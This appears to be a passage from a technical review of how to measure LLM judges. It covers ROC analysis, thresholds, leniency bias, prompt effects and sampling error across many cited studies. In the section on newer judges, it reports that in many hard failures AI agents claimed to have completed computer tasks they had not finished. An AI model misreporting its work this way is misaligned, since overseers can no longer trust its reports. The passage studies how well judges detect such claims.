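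| Model and problems | AUROC, verdict | AUROC, p(YES) | AUROC, probe | Caught, p(YES) | Caught, probe | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 30.8% | 40.2% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12.0% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27% |
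| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 15.7% | 17.0% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10% |

Reading the judge's probability instead of its verdict raised AUROC in all six cases, by between 0.145 and 0.291. In the second row, Qwen's verdicts on GSM8K had a balanced accuracy of 0.582, a J of only 0.16. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.873, which would allow a J of about 0.58 at the best threshold if the bell-curve model holds. Qwen's poor result came mostly from its default threshold, which made it look like a nearly useless judge to anyone who saw only the verdicts.

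Between 68% and 96% of the scores were below 0.02 or above 0.98, so a developer who tried round thresholds such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would see almost no change. But few of these scores are exactly equal, so the developer can set the threshold by rank instead, for example by failing the lowest 10%. The method also needs token probabilities, which some frontier models do not provide. Some commercial interfaces return them for only the 20 most likely tokens, but this is enough, since the restriction changed AUROC by less than 0.0001.

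The probe caught more errors than p(YES) in every case, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The gains on MATH were small partly because Llama got almost half of the problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers could catch at most 10% of its errors. Nearly every answer the probe flagged was wrong, so it came close to that limit.

A probe requires much more than p(YES), though. It needs access to the model's internals and thousands of labelled answers from the same model and task, and it has to be validated as a new judge. When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one set of problems and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27, and it did worse than p(YES) in five of six cases. The two sets also differed in numerical precision and answer length limit, so the change of problems may not explain the whole fall.

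Token probabilities can also refine a grade. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, average the possible grades, weighting each by its probability, instead of taking the likeliest one. They tested this on pairs of attempts at the same computer task, one successful and one failed. For one such pair, they repeated the grading 100 times:

| Method | Successful attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
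|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest grade, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average grade, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average grade, 20 grades | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The three methods score 56%, 69% and 77% when ties count as half, as in AUROC. Breaking the ties helped, but it also produced wrong orderings that the coarse judge never made.

Across many pairs, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the number of grades averaged went from 1 to 20. This figure gives no credit for ties, so some of the rise comes from breaking them. The average gap between successful and failed attempts rose only from 0.775 to 0.799 standard deviations. The judge saw both attempts in one prompt, so its scores may be relative to the other attempt, and the result does not show that one threshold would work across tasks.

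### Counting votes

If the judge passes an output in three of five runs, the output's score is 3/5. The strictest threshold on this score passes an output only if every run passes it. MagicSchool's rule, which counted a flag only when several runs agreed, is the most lenient.

Averaging repeated runs reduces random error but not consistent bias. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, averaging 16 runs instead of using one raised the accuracy of the finer scores from 74.7% to 77.5%. They attribute the diminishing returns to biases that the runs share.

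Repeated votes from one model tend to share the same errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between repeated runs on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs of answers. A correlation of 0 means that the runs err independently, and 1 means that they always err together. Juries made up of one Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and juries of one MiniMax model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Errors were not independent in juries of different models either.

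Correlation between errors also leaves fewer of the intermediate scores that a threshold needs. Under Yang and colleagues' statistical model, a judge that is right 80% of the time and votes five times on each output is unanimous on 33% of outputs if its errors are independent, 80% if their correlation is 0.7, and 97% if it is 0.95. At a correlation of 0.95, raising the number of votes required from one to five changes the verdict on at most 3% of outputs.

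The crowded token probabilities explain why. If p(YES) is above 0.98, five sampled runs will all return YES at least 90% of the time. Counting votes therefore usually doesn't distinguish 0.98 from 0.9999, while reading p(YES) does so in a single run. Votes make more sense when token probabilities are unavailable, or when the judge writes out its reasoning first, since that reasoning may differ between runs.

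### Strictness prompts

A change that moves only the threshold leaves the ROC curve where it was. Suppose a "be strict" prompt brings the running example's judge to an FPR of 0.10. The original curve has a TPR of 0.50 at that FPR. If the strict judge passes 50% of good outputs, the prompt has probably only moved the threshold. If it passes 40%, the prompt has made the judge worse, and if it passes 60%, the prompt has made it better.

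Prompts change how many outputs a judge passes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict set of safety instructions with a lenient one, and four judges changed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts. At least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe. A lower threshold would produce this pattern, but so would randomly passing some of the outputs that used to fail. If the running example's judge, at threshold 4, started passing a random half of those outputs, every change would be from fail to pass, and its TPR would rise to 0.85 and its FPR to 0.60. Lowering the threshold to 3 gives the same TPR with an FPR of 0.40.

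More detailed prompts tend to make judges stricter. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judge designs (ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort) on 600 answers to very hard questions. The judges were given the correct answers and were right 96.5% of the time on average. Detailed prompts hardly changed accuracy, but the share of errors that were false passes fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. With about 21 errors in 600 answers, this is a change from 17 false passes and 4 false rejections to 11 and 10. This looks like a moved threshold, although with so few errors a modest change in the curve could go unnoticed. The labels also came largely from the judges' own majority verdicts, so an error that nearly all of them shared would count as correct. Lower reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency,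 while switching models changed the share of false passes by up to 56 percentage points.

Other experiments suggest that a prompt can also change the ranking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton told a judge to be "extremely harsh, but fair" when grading short explanations written by four models. Average coherence grades for three of the models fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. The average for the fourth, gpt-oss, which was also the judge, fell from 4.86 to 3.63, putting it far behind the models it had been level with. Relevance grades stayed at about 5.00 for all four. Overton welcomes the wider spread of grades, but without reference labels we cannot tell whether the harsh grades were more accurate.

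A wider spread of grades can also be mistaken for better discrimination. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four models grade diabetes treatment plans from 0 to 100. A strict prompt produced grades only about 2 points lower than a lenient one. Giving the judge a checklist for each patient lowered grades by 8 to 50 points, depending on the question. It also widened the average gap between better and worse plans by a factor of 1.8 to 5.1, and the spread of all grades by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7. Stretching a scale widens every gap without changing the order of any two outputs, so at least part of this gain would not show up in AUROC.

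Switching to another model changes strictness much more. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), judges of exam essays ranged from 30 points more generous than human markers to 189 points harsher on a scale of 0 to 1,000, but their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Their severity also varied with essay quality, so adding a constant to a judge's scores would not correct it, though a threshold chosen on labelled essays still could.

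### Experiments that measure both

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured both d′ and the criterion c in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, but for models deciding whether to refuse a request, not for judges. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering, and the average criterion moved by 0.25. If d′ stays at 2.4, a shift of that size raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

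The researchers conclude that prompts mainly change the willingness to refuse. The type of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, against 8% for d′. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because c is half the sum of two z-values while d′ is their full difference, so the same sampling noise is twice as large in d′. In standard deviations, the largest reported difference between prompts was 0.21 for d′, close to the 0.25 for c. Some of the difference in d′ may come from the scoring, which counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse. Prompts seem to move c reliably and can also move d′ a little, in directions that vary between models.

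A shift in c can have several causes. In the study by Chen and colleagues, restaurant judges became stricter when a recommendation came with a detailed account of the checks behind it. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the judges gave the missing name as a reason for about 60% of false rejections. Adding the names eliminated that reason and sharply reduced false rejections, but some remained. In signal detection theory, all of this counts as a change of criterion, although much of it came from missing information that changing the threshold could not supply. The effect was concentrated in three open models, and the two Claude models barely changed.

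### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Cacioli tested whether it also controls strictness by having the three models each answer 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. The models were answering questions, not judging. Cacioli preregistered the prediction that temperature would move the criterion but change the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by no more than 0.016.

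The criterion moved, but AUROC also rose by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest temperatures. The share of right answers fell, in one case from 59% to 34%, so the models had not become more knowledgeable. Temperature changes the model's answers, so each setting produced a different set of right and wrong answers to tell apart. A judge grades fixed outputs, so this problem arises only if the judge reasons before its verdict.

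For a judge that answers immediately with YES or NO, we can work out the effect. Let L be the logarithm of the probability of YES divided by that of NO. At temperature T, the judge says YES with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−L/T))

If L is positive, the probability of a YES verdict is above one half at every temperature. Raising T therefore leaves the boundary between likely passes and likely fails at L = 0. It only makes the verdicts more random, which pulls both the TPR and the FPR towards 0.5. The developer can move the boundary by adding a constant to L, which is the same as choosing a different threshold for p(YES).

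### Two meanings of AUROC

Some papers instead use AUROC to measure how well a confidence score separates the judge's right verdicts from its wrong ones. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way. The paper estimates how reliable each verdict is from the judge's internal activations, and uses the estimates to decide which mistakes to emphasise in further training. It also warns that a judge can assign a high probability to a wrong verdict.

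The two AUROCs can differ widely for the same judge. At threshold 4, the running example's judge gives 150 right verdicts and 50 wrong ones. Suppose its confidence is the distance between the score and the cut, so it is most confident about outputs that score 1 and least confident about those that score 3 or 4. The AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones is then 0.65, while the AUROC for separating good outputs from bad ones is still 0.81. For a perfect judge, the AUROC for separating good outputs from bad ones is 1, but the AUROC for verdicts is undefined because none of them are wrong.

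A developer can still get an ROC curve from a reliability score. If the score is a calibrated probability r that the verdict is right, the output has probability r of being acceptable after a pass and 1 − r after a fail. The developer can set a threshold on this probability.

### Testing whether a control moves only the threshold

To test whether a prompt or another control moves only the threshold, a developer can have the judge grade the same labelled outputs under both settings, record a graded score or token probability each time, and plot a full curve for each setting. As in Cacioli's study, the developer should decide beforehand how small a difference in AUROC is negligible, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because even a large change in the judge may not be statistically significant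 in a small sample. Curves with equal areas can cross, so the developer should also compare the TPRs at a few fixed FPRs.

A judge could have identical ROC curves under two settings and still rank the outputs differently. If only the threshold has moved, every output that passes under the strict setting should also pass under the lenient one. Judges are somewhat random, so there will be exceptions, and running the judge twice under one setting shows how many to expect.

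This takes a lot of labels. For a judge like the one in the running example, Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of an AUROC implies that a developer needs about 800 acceptable and 800 unacceptable outputs for an 80% chance of confirming that two equal AUROCs differ by less than 0.02, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two estimates. A developer who can't collect that many labels can keep the prompt fixed and change the score cutoff, which by definition moves only the threshold.

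## Are automated judges too lenient?

Many studies report that language-model judges pass too many bad outputs. The cause could be a threshold that is too lenient, which is easy to correct, or a weak ability to tell good outputs from bad, which changing the threshold won't improve.

### Leniency as guessing

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that measured leniency. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and eleven language models and two string-matching rules marked the answers correct or incorrect using a list of accepted answers. Human markers agreed with one another almost perfectly on this task, so differences of opinion explain few of the judges' errors.

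The researchers describe each judge with two numbers. With probability P_c, the judge gives the right verdict. Otherwise it guesses, and passes the answer with probability P₊, its leniency bias. So

TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₊

FPR = (1 − P_c) × P₊

Subtracting the FPR from the TPR gives P_c, which is Youden's J. P₊ is the FPR divided by the sum of the FPR and the false rejection rate. It exceeds 0.5 when the share of bad answers the judge passes is larger than the share of good answers it fails, which is also when the criterion c is negative. Ten of the eleven language models had a P₊ above 0.5, ranging from 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.99 for Llama 2 70B.

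Under the guessing model, a lenient threshold can look like a lack of skill. The model assumes that if only P₊ changes, TPR and FPR change by the same amount, so J stays fixed. But on a curved ROC, J changes with the threshold, so the running example's judge would appear less reliable at threshold 2 than at threshold 4.

Llama 2 70B may be a real case. Its P_c was 0.66, against 0.87 for GPT-4 Turbo. The published figures imply a TPR of about 0.997 and an FPR of 0.34 for Llama, and 0.96 and 0.09 for GPT-4 Turbo. With two bell curves of equal width, both have a d′ of about 3.1, and Llama only has a much more lenient threshold. (The estimate for Llama is rough because its TPR is so close to 1.)

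A judge can be lenient in this sense without inflating scores. GPT-4 Turbo gave the nine models an average score of 68.6%, slightly below the human markers' 69.8%. About 70% of the answers were correct, so failing 4% of the correct ones lowers the average about as much as passing 9% of the wrong ones raises it.

Some of the leniency also came from the judges' standard prompt, which did not mention underspecified answers, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. The human markers' guidelines told them to fail such answers. GPT-4 Turbo caught only 34% of them, compared with 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing.

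### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a much larger imbalance on a harder task. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all fourteen. Experts labelled the 5,973 items of feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (TPR) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (TNR). Their accuracy could still be high because only about 7.5% of the items were invalid. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would be right about 91% of the time, and one that passed everything would be right about 92.5%.

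Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception, with the highest TNR (53.5%) and the lowest TPR (83.8%). Its J is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. Its raw pass rates would still be further from the truth. If 92.5% of the feedback is valid, Gemini would pass 81% of all the feedback, and the more lenient judge would pass 94%. The largest error by any single judge in the study was also an underestimate, with 75.2% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus passed when 92.8% was valid.

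Jain and colleagues call the pattern agreeableness bias. They do not ask whether the cause is the threshold or poor separation, but their figures allow a rough calculation under the equal-width bell-curve model:

| Judge | TPR | TNR | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the reported bounds | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.838 | 0.535 | 0.37 | 1.07 | −0.45 |

On these assumptions, the two judges are equally able to separate valid from invalid feedback, with an AUROC of about 0.78, and differ only in strictness. Both thresholds are too lenient for catching errors, but neither judge separates valid from invalid feedback well. Even the best threshold on this curve passes only 70% of valid feedback and rejects only 70% of invalid feedback (J = 0.41). Rejecting 80% of the invalid feedback would mean also rejecting about 41% of the valid feedback.

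The first row combines two bounds, 96% and 25%, that most judges fell outside, so it does not describe a real judge. A judge with rates of 99% and 25% would have a d′ of 1.65, and one with rates of 96% and 10% would have a d′ of 0.47. The close match with Gemini is therefore partly a coincidence of the chosen figures.

### Vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues tried two ways to correct for the bias. The simpler one is a minority veto, which fails an item if at least a set number of the fourteen judges call it invalid. The researchers used the human labels to choose the number of votes, and four worked best. With that threshold, the panel had a TPR of 95.5% and a TNR of 30.9%, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote. Its largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 2.8 points. A majority vote's largest error was 4.8 points, even after the researchers had repaired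 many missing verdicts.

The veto estimates the share of valid feedback well mainly because its errors largely cancel. When 92.5% of the feedback is valid, false passes add 5.2 points to the pass rate and false rejections remove 4.2. The net error of 1 point is small enough for a benchmark score, but a school that used the panel to filter feedback would still show students 69% of the invalid items.

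Adding judges helped little because they missed the same errors. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all fourteen judges, so even a rule that fails an item when any one judge rejects it would pass them. That rule could also fail up to 42% of the valid items, since all fourteen judges correctly passed only 58%. Treating the number of votes as a score and joining these operating points with straight lines gives the panel an AUROC of about 0.7. The bell-curve model gives 0.80 from the four-vote point alone. By either estimate, the panel separates valid from invalid feedback only moderately well.

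The other correction is a regression, which also assumes that a judge's pass rate depends only on its TPR, its TNR and the share g of the feedback that is valid. Fourteen judges and fourteen feedback writers give 196 pass rates, from which the regression estimates 42 unknowns, namely g for each writer and the TPR and TNR of each judge. The pass rates alone cannot determine these, because lenient judges of weak feedback and accurate judges of strong feedback can produce the same pass rates. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points.

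The researchers therefore penalised estimates that departed from the values in the labelled data, with the heaviest penalty on the TNRs. Labels for one model's feedback reduced the error to the level of the best veto, and labels for five reduced it to 1.2 points. The paper calls this a twofold improvement on the veto, but the 1.2 is an average over six rounds, each with one model held out, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six errors. With labels for four or more models, even the worst round had a smaller error than the best veto. Like the veto, the regression corrects only the overall share and does not identify which items are invalid.

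### Examples in the prompt

Jain and colleagues' prompt included one worked example, in which the feedback was valid, and this may have encouraged the judges to pass more feedback. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested how much such examples matter. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared answers about videos with reference answers. They used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt.

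The judge was much more lenient when three of its four examples were acceptances, but it was not correspondingly strict when most were rejections. On the NExT-QA dataset, where people accepted 56.5% of the answers, the judge accepted 86% when three examples were acceptances and between 55% and 58% when half or more were rejections. On MSVD-QA, where people accepted 63.5%, the judge's rates were 83% and between 61.5% and 66%, respectively.

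The paper reports the false passes and false rejections, so we can calculate d′ and c for NExT-QA:

| Acceptances among the four examples | TPR | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| 2 (first set) | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| 2 (second set) | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.84 | −1.12 |

The mostly positive examples moved the criterion by about one standard deviation, but d′ stayed within the range of the other example sets. The leniency in this case was therefore a threshold problem, and balanced examples removed it. The judge was still not good, because its d′ was below 1 with every set.

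Only one set of examples was mostly positive, and it also had a different mix of question types. In prompts with a single example, a positive example also led to higher scores than a negative one, by 5 points on one dataset and 7 on the other. The choice of examples may affect larger models less.

### Search results

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, were lenient when judging whether passages were relevant to a search query. On yes/no questions, the models rated 19% to 45% of passages higher than people had, and 2% to 11% of passages lower.

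Part of this gap comes from where people set the cutoff for relevance. The human grades ran from 0 to 3, and only grades of 2 and 3 officially count as relevant. A passage that was only related to the query got a 1, so a judge that called it relevant was overrating it. When the models graded on the same four-point scale and the researchers applied the official cutoff, overrating fell.

The models also seem limited in how well they rank passages. Yu and colleagues showed them pairs of passages with different human ratings, in both orders. The models changed their preference with the order in 24% to 45% of pairs. Yu and colleagues emphasise that the models were right on 85% to 93% of the pairs where they answered consistently. If we count the inconsistent pairs as half right, as AUROC counts ties, accuracy falls to between 72% and 77%.

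### Newer judges

The fourteen models in Jain and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 27 judges, including several newer models, could tell whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer or phone. Human annotators labelled 1,019 records of such tasks, 57% of them as failures. The study also used a hard subset of 284 records, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed.

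On the full set, 23 of the 27 judges were still lenient, in that they passed a larger share of the successes than the share of failures they rejected. But the imbalance was much smaller than in the programming feedback study, even for the same models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 69% and 74% of failures here, while no judge in the feedback study rejected more than 53.5% of the invalid items. The 2025 pattern therefore depended on the task as well as the models.

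The published rates give these values of d′ and c, again under the equal-width model:

| Judge | TPR / TNR, full set | d′ | c | TPR / TNR, hard subset | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 2.57 | −0.06 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.98 / 0.80 | 2.81 | −0.55 | 0.91 / 0.46 | 1.21 | −0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.81 / 0.87 | 2.01 | 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
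| GPT-4o | 0.97 / 0.69 | 2.35 | −0.68 | 0.91 / 0.17 | 0.38 | −1.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.99 / 0.55 | 2.49 | −1.12 | 0.98 / 0.03 | 0.04 | −1.98 |

On the full set, the judges differ mostly in their thresholds. Qwen's accuracy is 74% and Claude Opus's is 90%, but their d′ values are nearly equal. The hard subset suggests that a stricter threshold alone would not fix Qwen. It passed 98% of both the successes and the failures there, so its verdicts contained almost no information. Claude Opus had a balanced threshold on the same records, but its d′ was only about 1.

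In many of the hard failures, the agent claimed to have finished a task it had not finished. Sun and colleagues argue that judges rely too much on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 23% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. But that text also contains evidence, since accuracy fell by 7 points without it. If the judges cannot distinguish false claims from true ones, raising the threshold will reject both.

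The judges also graded how well the agent had carried out the tasks it completed. Sun and colleagues conclude that the judges can tell levels of quality apart but set the thresholds in the wrong places. The AUROCs support this only weakly, since the highest, from GPT-5.5, was 0.667.

Some current judges err towards leniency and others towards strictness. On the 124 answers on which most but not all of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judge designs agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass, while every error by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss-120b was a false rejection. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured them.

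### Judges that are too strict

Automated judges often grade essays more harshly than people do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the decision model Jev and three fast language models with human raters. On essays by English learners, 36.3% of the human ratings were a 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with at most 4.2% of any judge's ratings. If passing required a 4, each judge could pass at most 12% of what people would pass, even if people agreed with all its high ratings. On average, the judges also gave lower ratings than people did in five of the study's six other sets of outputs, which included dialogue and answers to questions.

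The size of the gap on the essays depends partly on rounding. Nearly half of the average human ratings lay halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. Another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, rated the essays 0.46 levels too low by these labels, but its ratings would be almost exactly right if the halves were rounded down. The judges also worked from rewritten grading criteria, which may have left out conventions that the human raters knew. A lower cut could correct for a convention that shifts every rating down, but not for one that changes which essays deserve the higher rating.

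Test suites can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a benchmark of 500 programming problems. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description did not mention.

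That makes about 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject good solutions and unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones. It therefore cannot show whether the benchmark was too strict overall.

Lowering the threshold would not fix many of these suites. In one problem, the tests import a function that isn't named in the description. A correct program that uses another name crashes before any test runs, so it scores zero and fails at any threshold above zero. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description mentions only one. Accepting a partial score would pass programs that fix the described bug, but it could also pass programs that fix only the others. OpenAI also found that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass because they knew the unstated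 requirements, so such tests partly rank programs by what the model remembers.

### What would settle the question

Most of these studies report only one pass/fail operating point per judge, but whether a judge is too lenient depends heavily on the rest of its ROC curve. For example, a developer might want the judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 to reject 80% of invalid feedback. If the scores for valid and invalid feedback followed bell curves of equal width, the judge would still pass 59% of valid feedback. With a z-ROC slope of 0.6, similar to the slopes Cacioli measured in two language models answering trivia questions, it would pass 80%. If its scores contained no information beyond the verdict, the developer could only reject some of the passes at random, and 26% of valid feedback would get through.

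A better study would collect graded scores or token probabilities from current judges and plot full ROC curves on several tasks. J will rise substantially as the threshold gets stricter if leniency is mainly a threshold problem, but will stay low at every threshold if the judge can't separate good outputs from bad ones well. The study should plot hard failures separately, because easy failures can make a judge's separation look much better than it is where errors are most likely. It also needs many bad outputs, since even the 453 invalid items in Jain and colleagues' labelled data would leave only about 23 false passes at an FPR of 5%.

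## Do measured error rates hold for new outputs?

All three views of how to assess a judge use a curve or a pair of rates measured on a labelled sample. The developer then applies the judge to new, unlabelled outputs. The measured rates may not hold for these outputs because the sample was small, the new outputs differ from the sample, or the original labels were doubtful.

### Sampling error

Suppose a judge passes 45 of 50 acceptable outputs. Its measured TPR is 0.90, but a judge with a true TPR of 0.80 would do at least as well about one time in twenty. A 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate p for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/50). For this judge, the interval runs from 0.79 to 0.96. The simpler textbook interval calculates the standard error from the measured rate, which works badly near 0 and 1. If a judge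 passes 50 out of 50, the textbook interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.93 to 1. Four times as many labels roughly halve the width, so 180 passes out of 200 give an interval of 0.85 to 0.93.

The FPR has its own interval, and the uncertainty in J comes from both rates. At threshold 4, the judge in the running example has a J of 0.50 on 100 outputs of each kind, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.62.

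AUROC is harder because it compares pairs, and pairs that share an output are not independent. The running example has 10,000 pairs but only 200 outputs. Hanley and McNeil's formula allows for this. With A for the AUROC, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable outputs,

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₀ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random acceptable outputs both outscore the same unacceptable one, and Q₀ is the chance that one acceptable output outscores two random unacceptable ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ as A/(2 − A) and Q₀ as 2A²/(1 + A). In the running example, these are 0.686 and 0.730, so the standard error is 0.030 and the interval runs from 0.75 to 0.87. Treating the 10,000 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.004.

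The bootstrap gives an interval for the AUROC without a formula. The developer draws 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable outputs from the labelled set with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the AUROC. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. For the running example, the standard error is 0.029. The same procedure works for partial AUROC and for the TPR at a fixed FPR. It also works for the difference between two judges if each draw keeps both judges' scores for an output together. If the 200 outputs came from only 20 tasks, the developer should draw tasks instead of outputs, because outputs from the same task tend to resemble each other.

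The strict end of the curve is the least certain, because it depends on the few bad outputs with the highest scores. At threshold 5, the running example's judge passes 5 of 100 bad outputs, and the interval for its FPR runs from 0.02 to 0.11. If 10% of outputs are acceptable, precision could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.67, even if the TPR is exactly 0.40. The curve is also steepest at the strict end, and where its slope is 8, an error of 0.02 in the FPR shifts the estimated TPR at a given FPR by 0.16. A developer who sees no false passes among 100 bad outputs can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the FPR is below 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 bad outputs with no false passes. If 5% of outputs are bad, that means labelling about 6,000 outputs.

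### Too few shared labels

Some validation methods compare the judge with individual people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose testing whether a judge agrees with a group of annotators at least as well as a human member of the group does. Such comparisons need outputs labelled by several people, but in large projects each annotator may see only a small share.

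According to an AI-written summary in the news digest SnipVote, *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026) found that 25% of decisions about whether to deploy a judge could be wrong when each pair of annotators had only 5% of labels in common. Validation could also pick the wrong judge out of ten candidates 65% of the time, compared with 90% for a random pick. The summary recommends an overlap of about 25% for judges that are not borderline. It also recommends choosing the shared outputs from the most informative groups, which can halve the number of wrongly rejected judges compared with random selection.

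Sparse labels are less of a problem if the test is designed for them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a version of the annotator test that needs no shared annotators. In simulations, when a judge was worse than the human annotators, the test approved it less than 5% of the time, and the results barely changed when each annotator labelled a single item. The test needs more items when the labels are only pass or fail, or when few people label each item.

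*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that a relatively small number of annotations was enough to tell judges apart reliably. The number needed depends mostly on how far apart the judges' accuracies are. If their errors are independent, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% will beat one with 70% in more than 99% of samples of 50 labels, but a judge with 82% will beat one with 80% in only about 60% of them.

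### A new mix and new kinds of output

More labels reduce sampling error, but the measured error rates apply to new outputs only if the labelled outputs resemble them. If only the share of acceptable outputs changes, TPR, FPR and AUROC stay the same, precision changes, and the Rogan–Gladen correction still recovers the true pass rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes the correction as unbiased under "distribution shift", but Fiedler points out that this result assumes a verdict depends only on whether the output is correct, and not, for example, on which system wrote it. Jain and colleagues' regression for programming feedback also assumes stable error rates.

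If the outputs become harder to judge, the grader's error rates change. Doctors call this the spectrum effect. A test validated on severely ill patients and healthy volunteers will do worse in a clinic, where many patients have mild disease or another illness with similar symptoms.

Suppose that 80 of the 100 unacceptable outputs in the running example are blatant failures and 20 are subtle. At threshold 4, the judge passes 8 of the blatant ones and 12 of the subtle ones, which gives the FPR of 0.20. If half of a new system's failures are subtle, the FPR rises to 0.35, even though the judge still passes 10% of blatant failures and 60% of subtle ones. AUROC falls too, because it is an average over the unacceptable outputs. If it is 0.87 for blatant failures and 0.60 for subtle ones, it drops from 0.81 to 0.73 overall.

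If the new system's true pass rate is 60% and the TPR stays at 0.70, correcting with the old error rates gives:

| Judge's TNR on the new system | Measured pass rate | Corrected with the old rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (no change) | 50% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 52% | 64% |
| 0.70 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.65 | 56% | 72% |

When half of the new system's failures are subtle, it appears to be 12 points better than an old system of the same quality. The error in the corrected pass rate is the fall in TNR times the share of bad outputs, divided by J. When the TNR falls by more than about 8 points, the raw pass rate is closer to the truth than the corrected one. Grading more outputs narrows the interval but doesn't remove this error.

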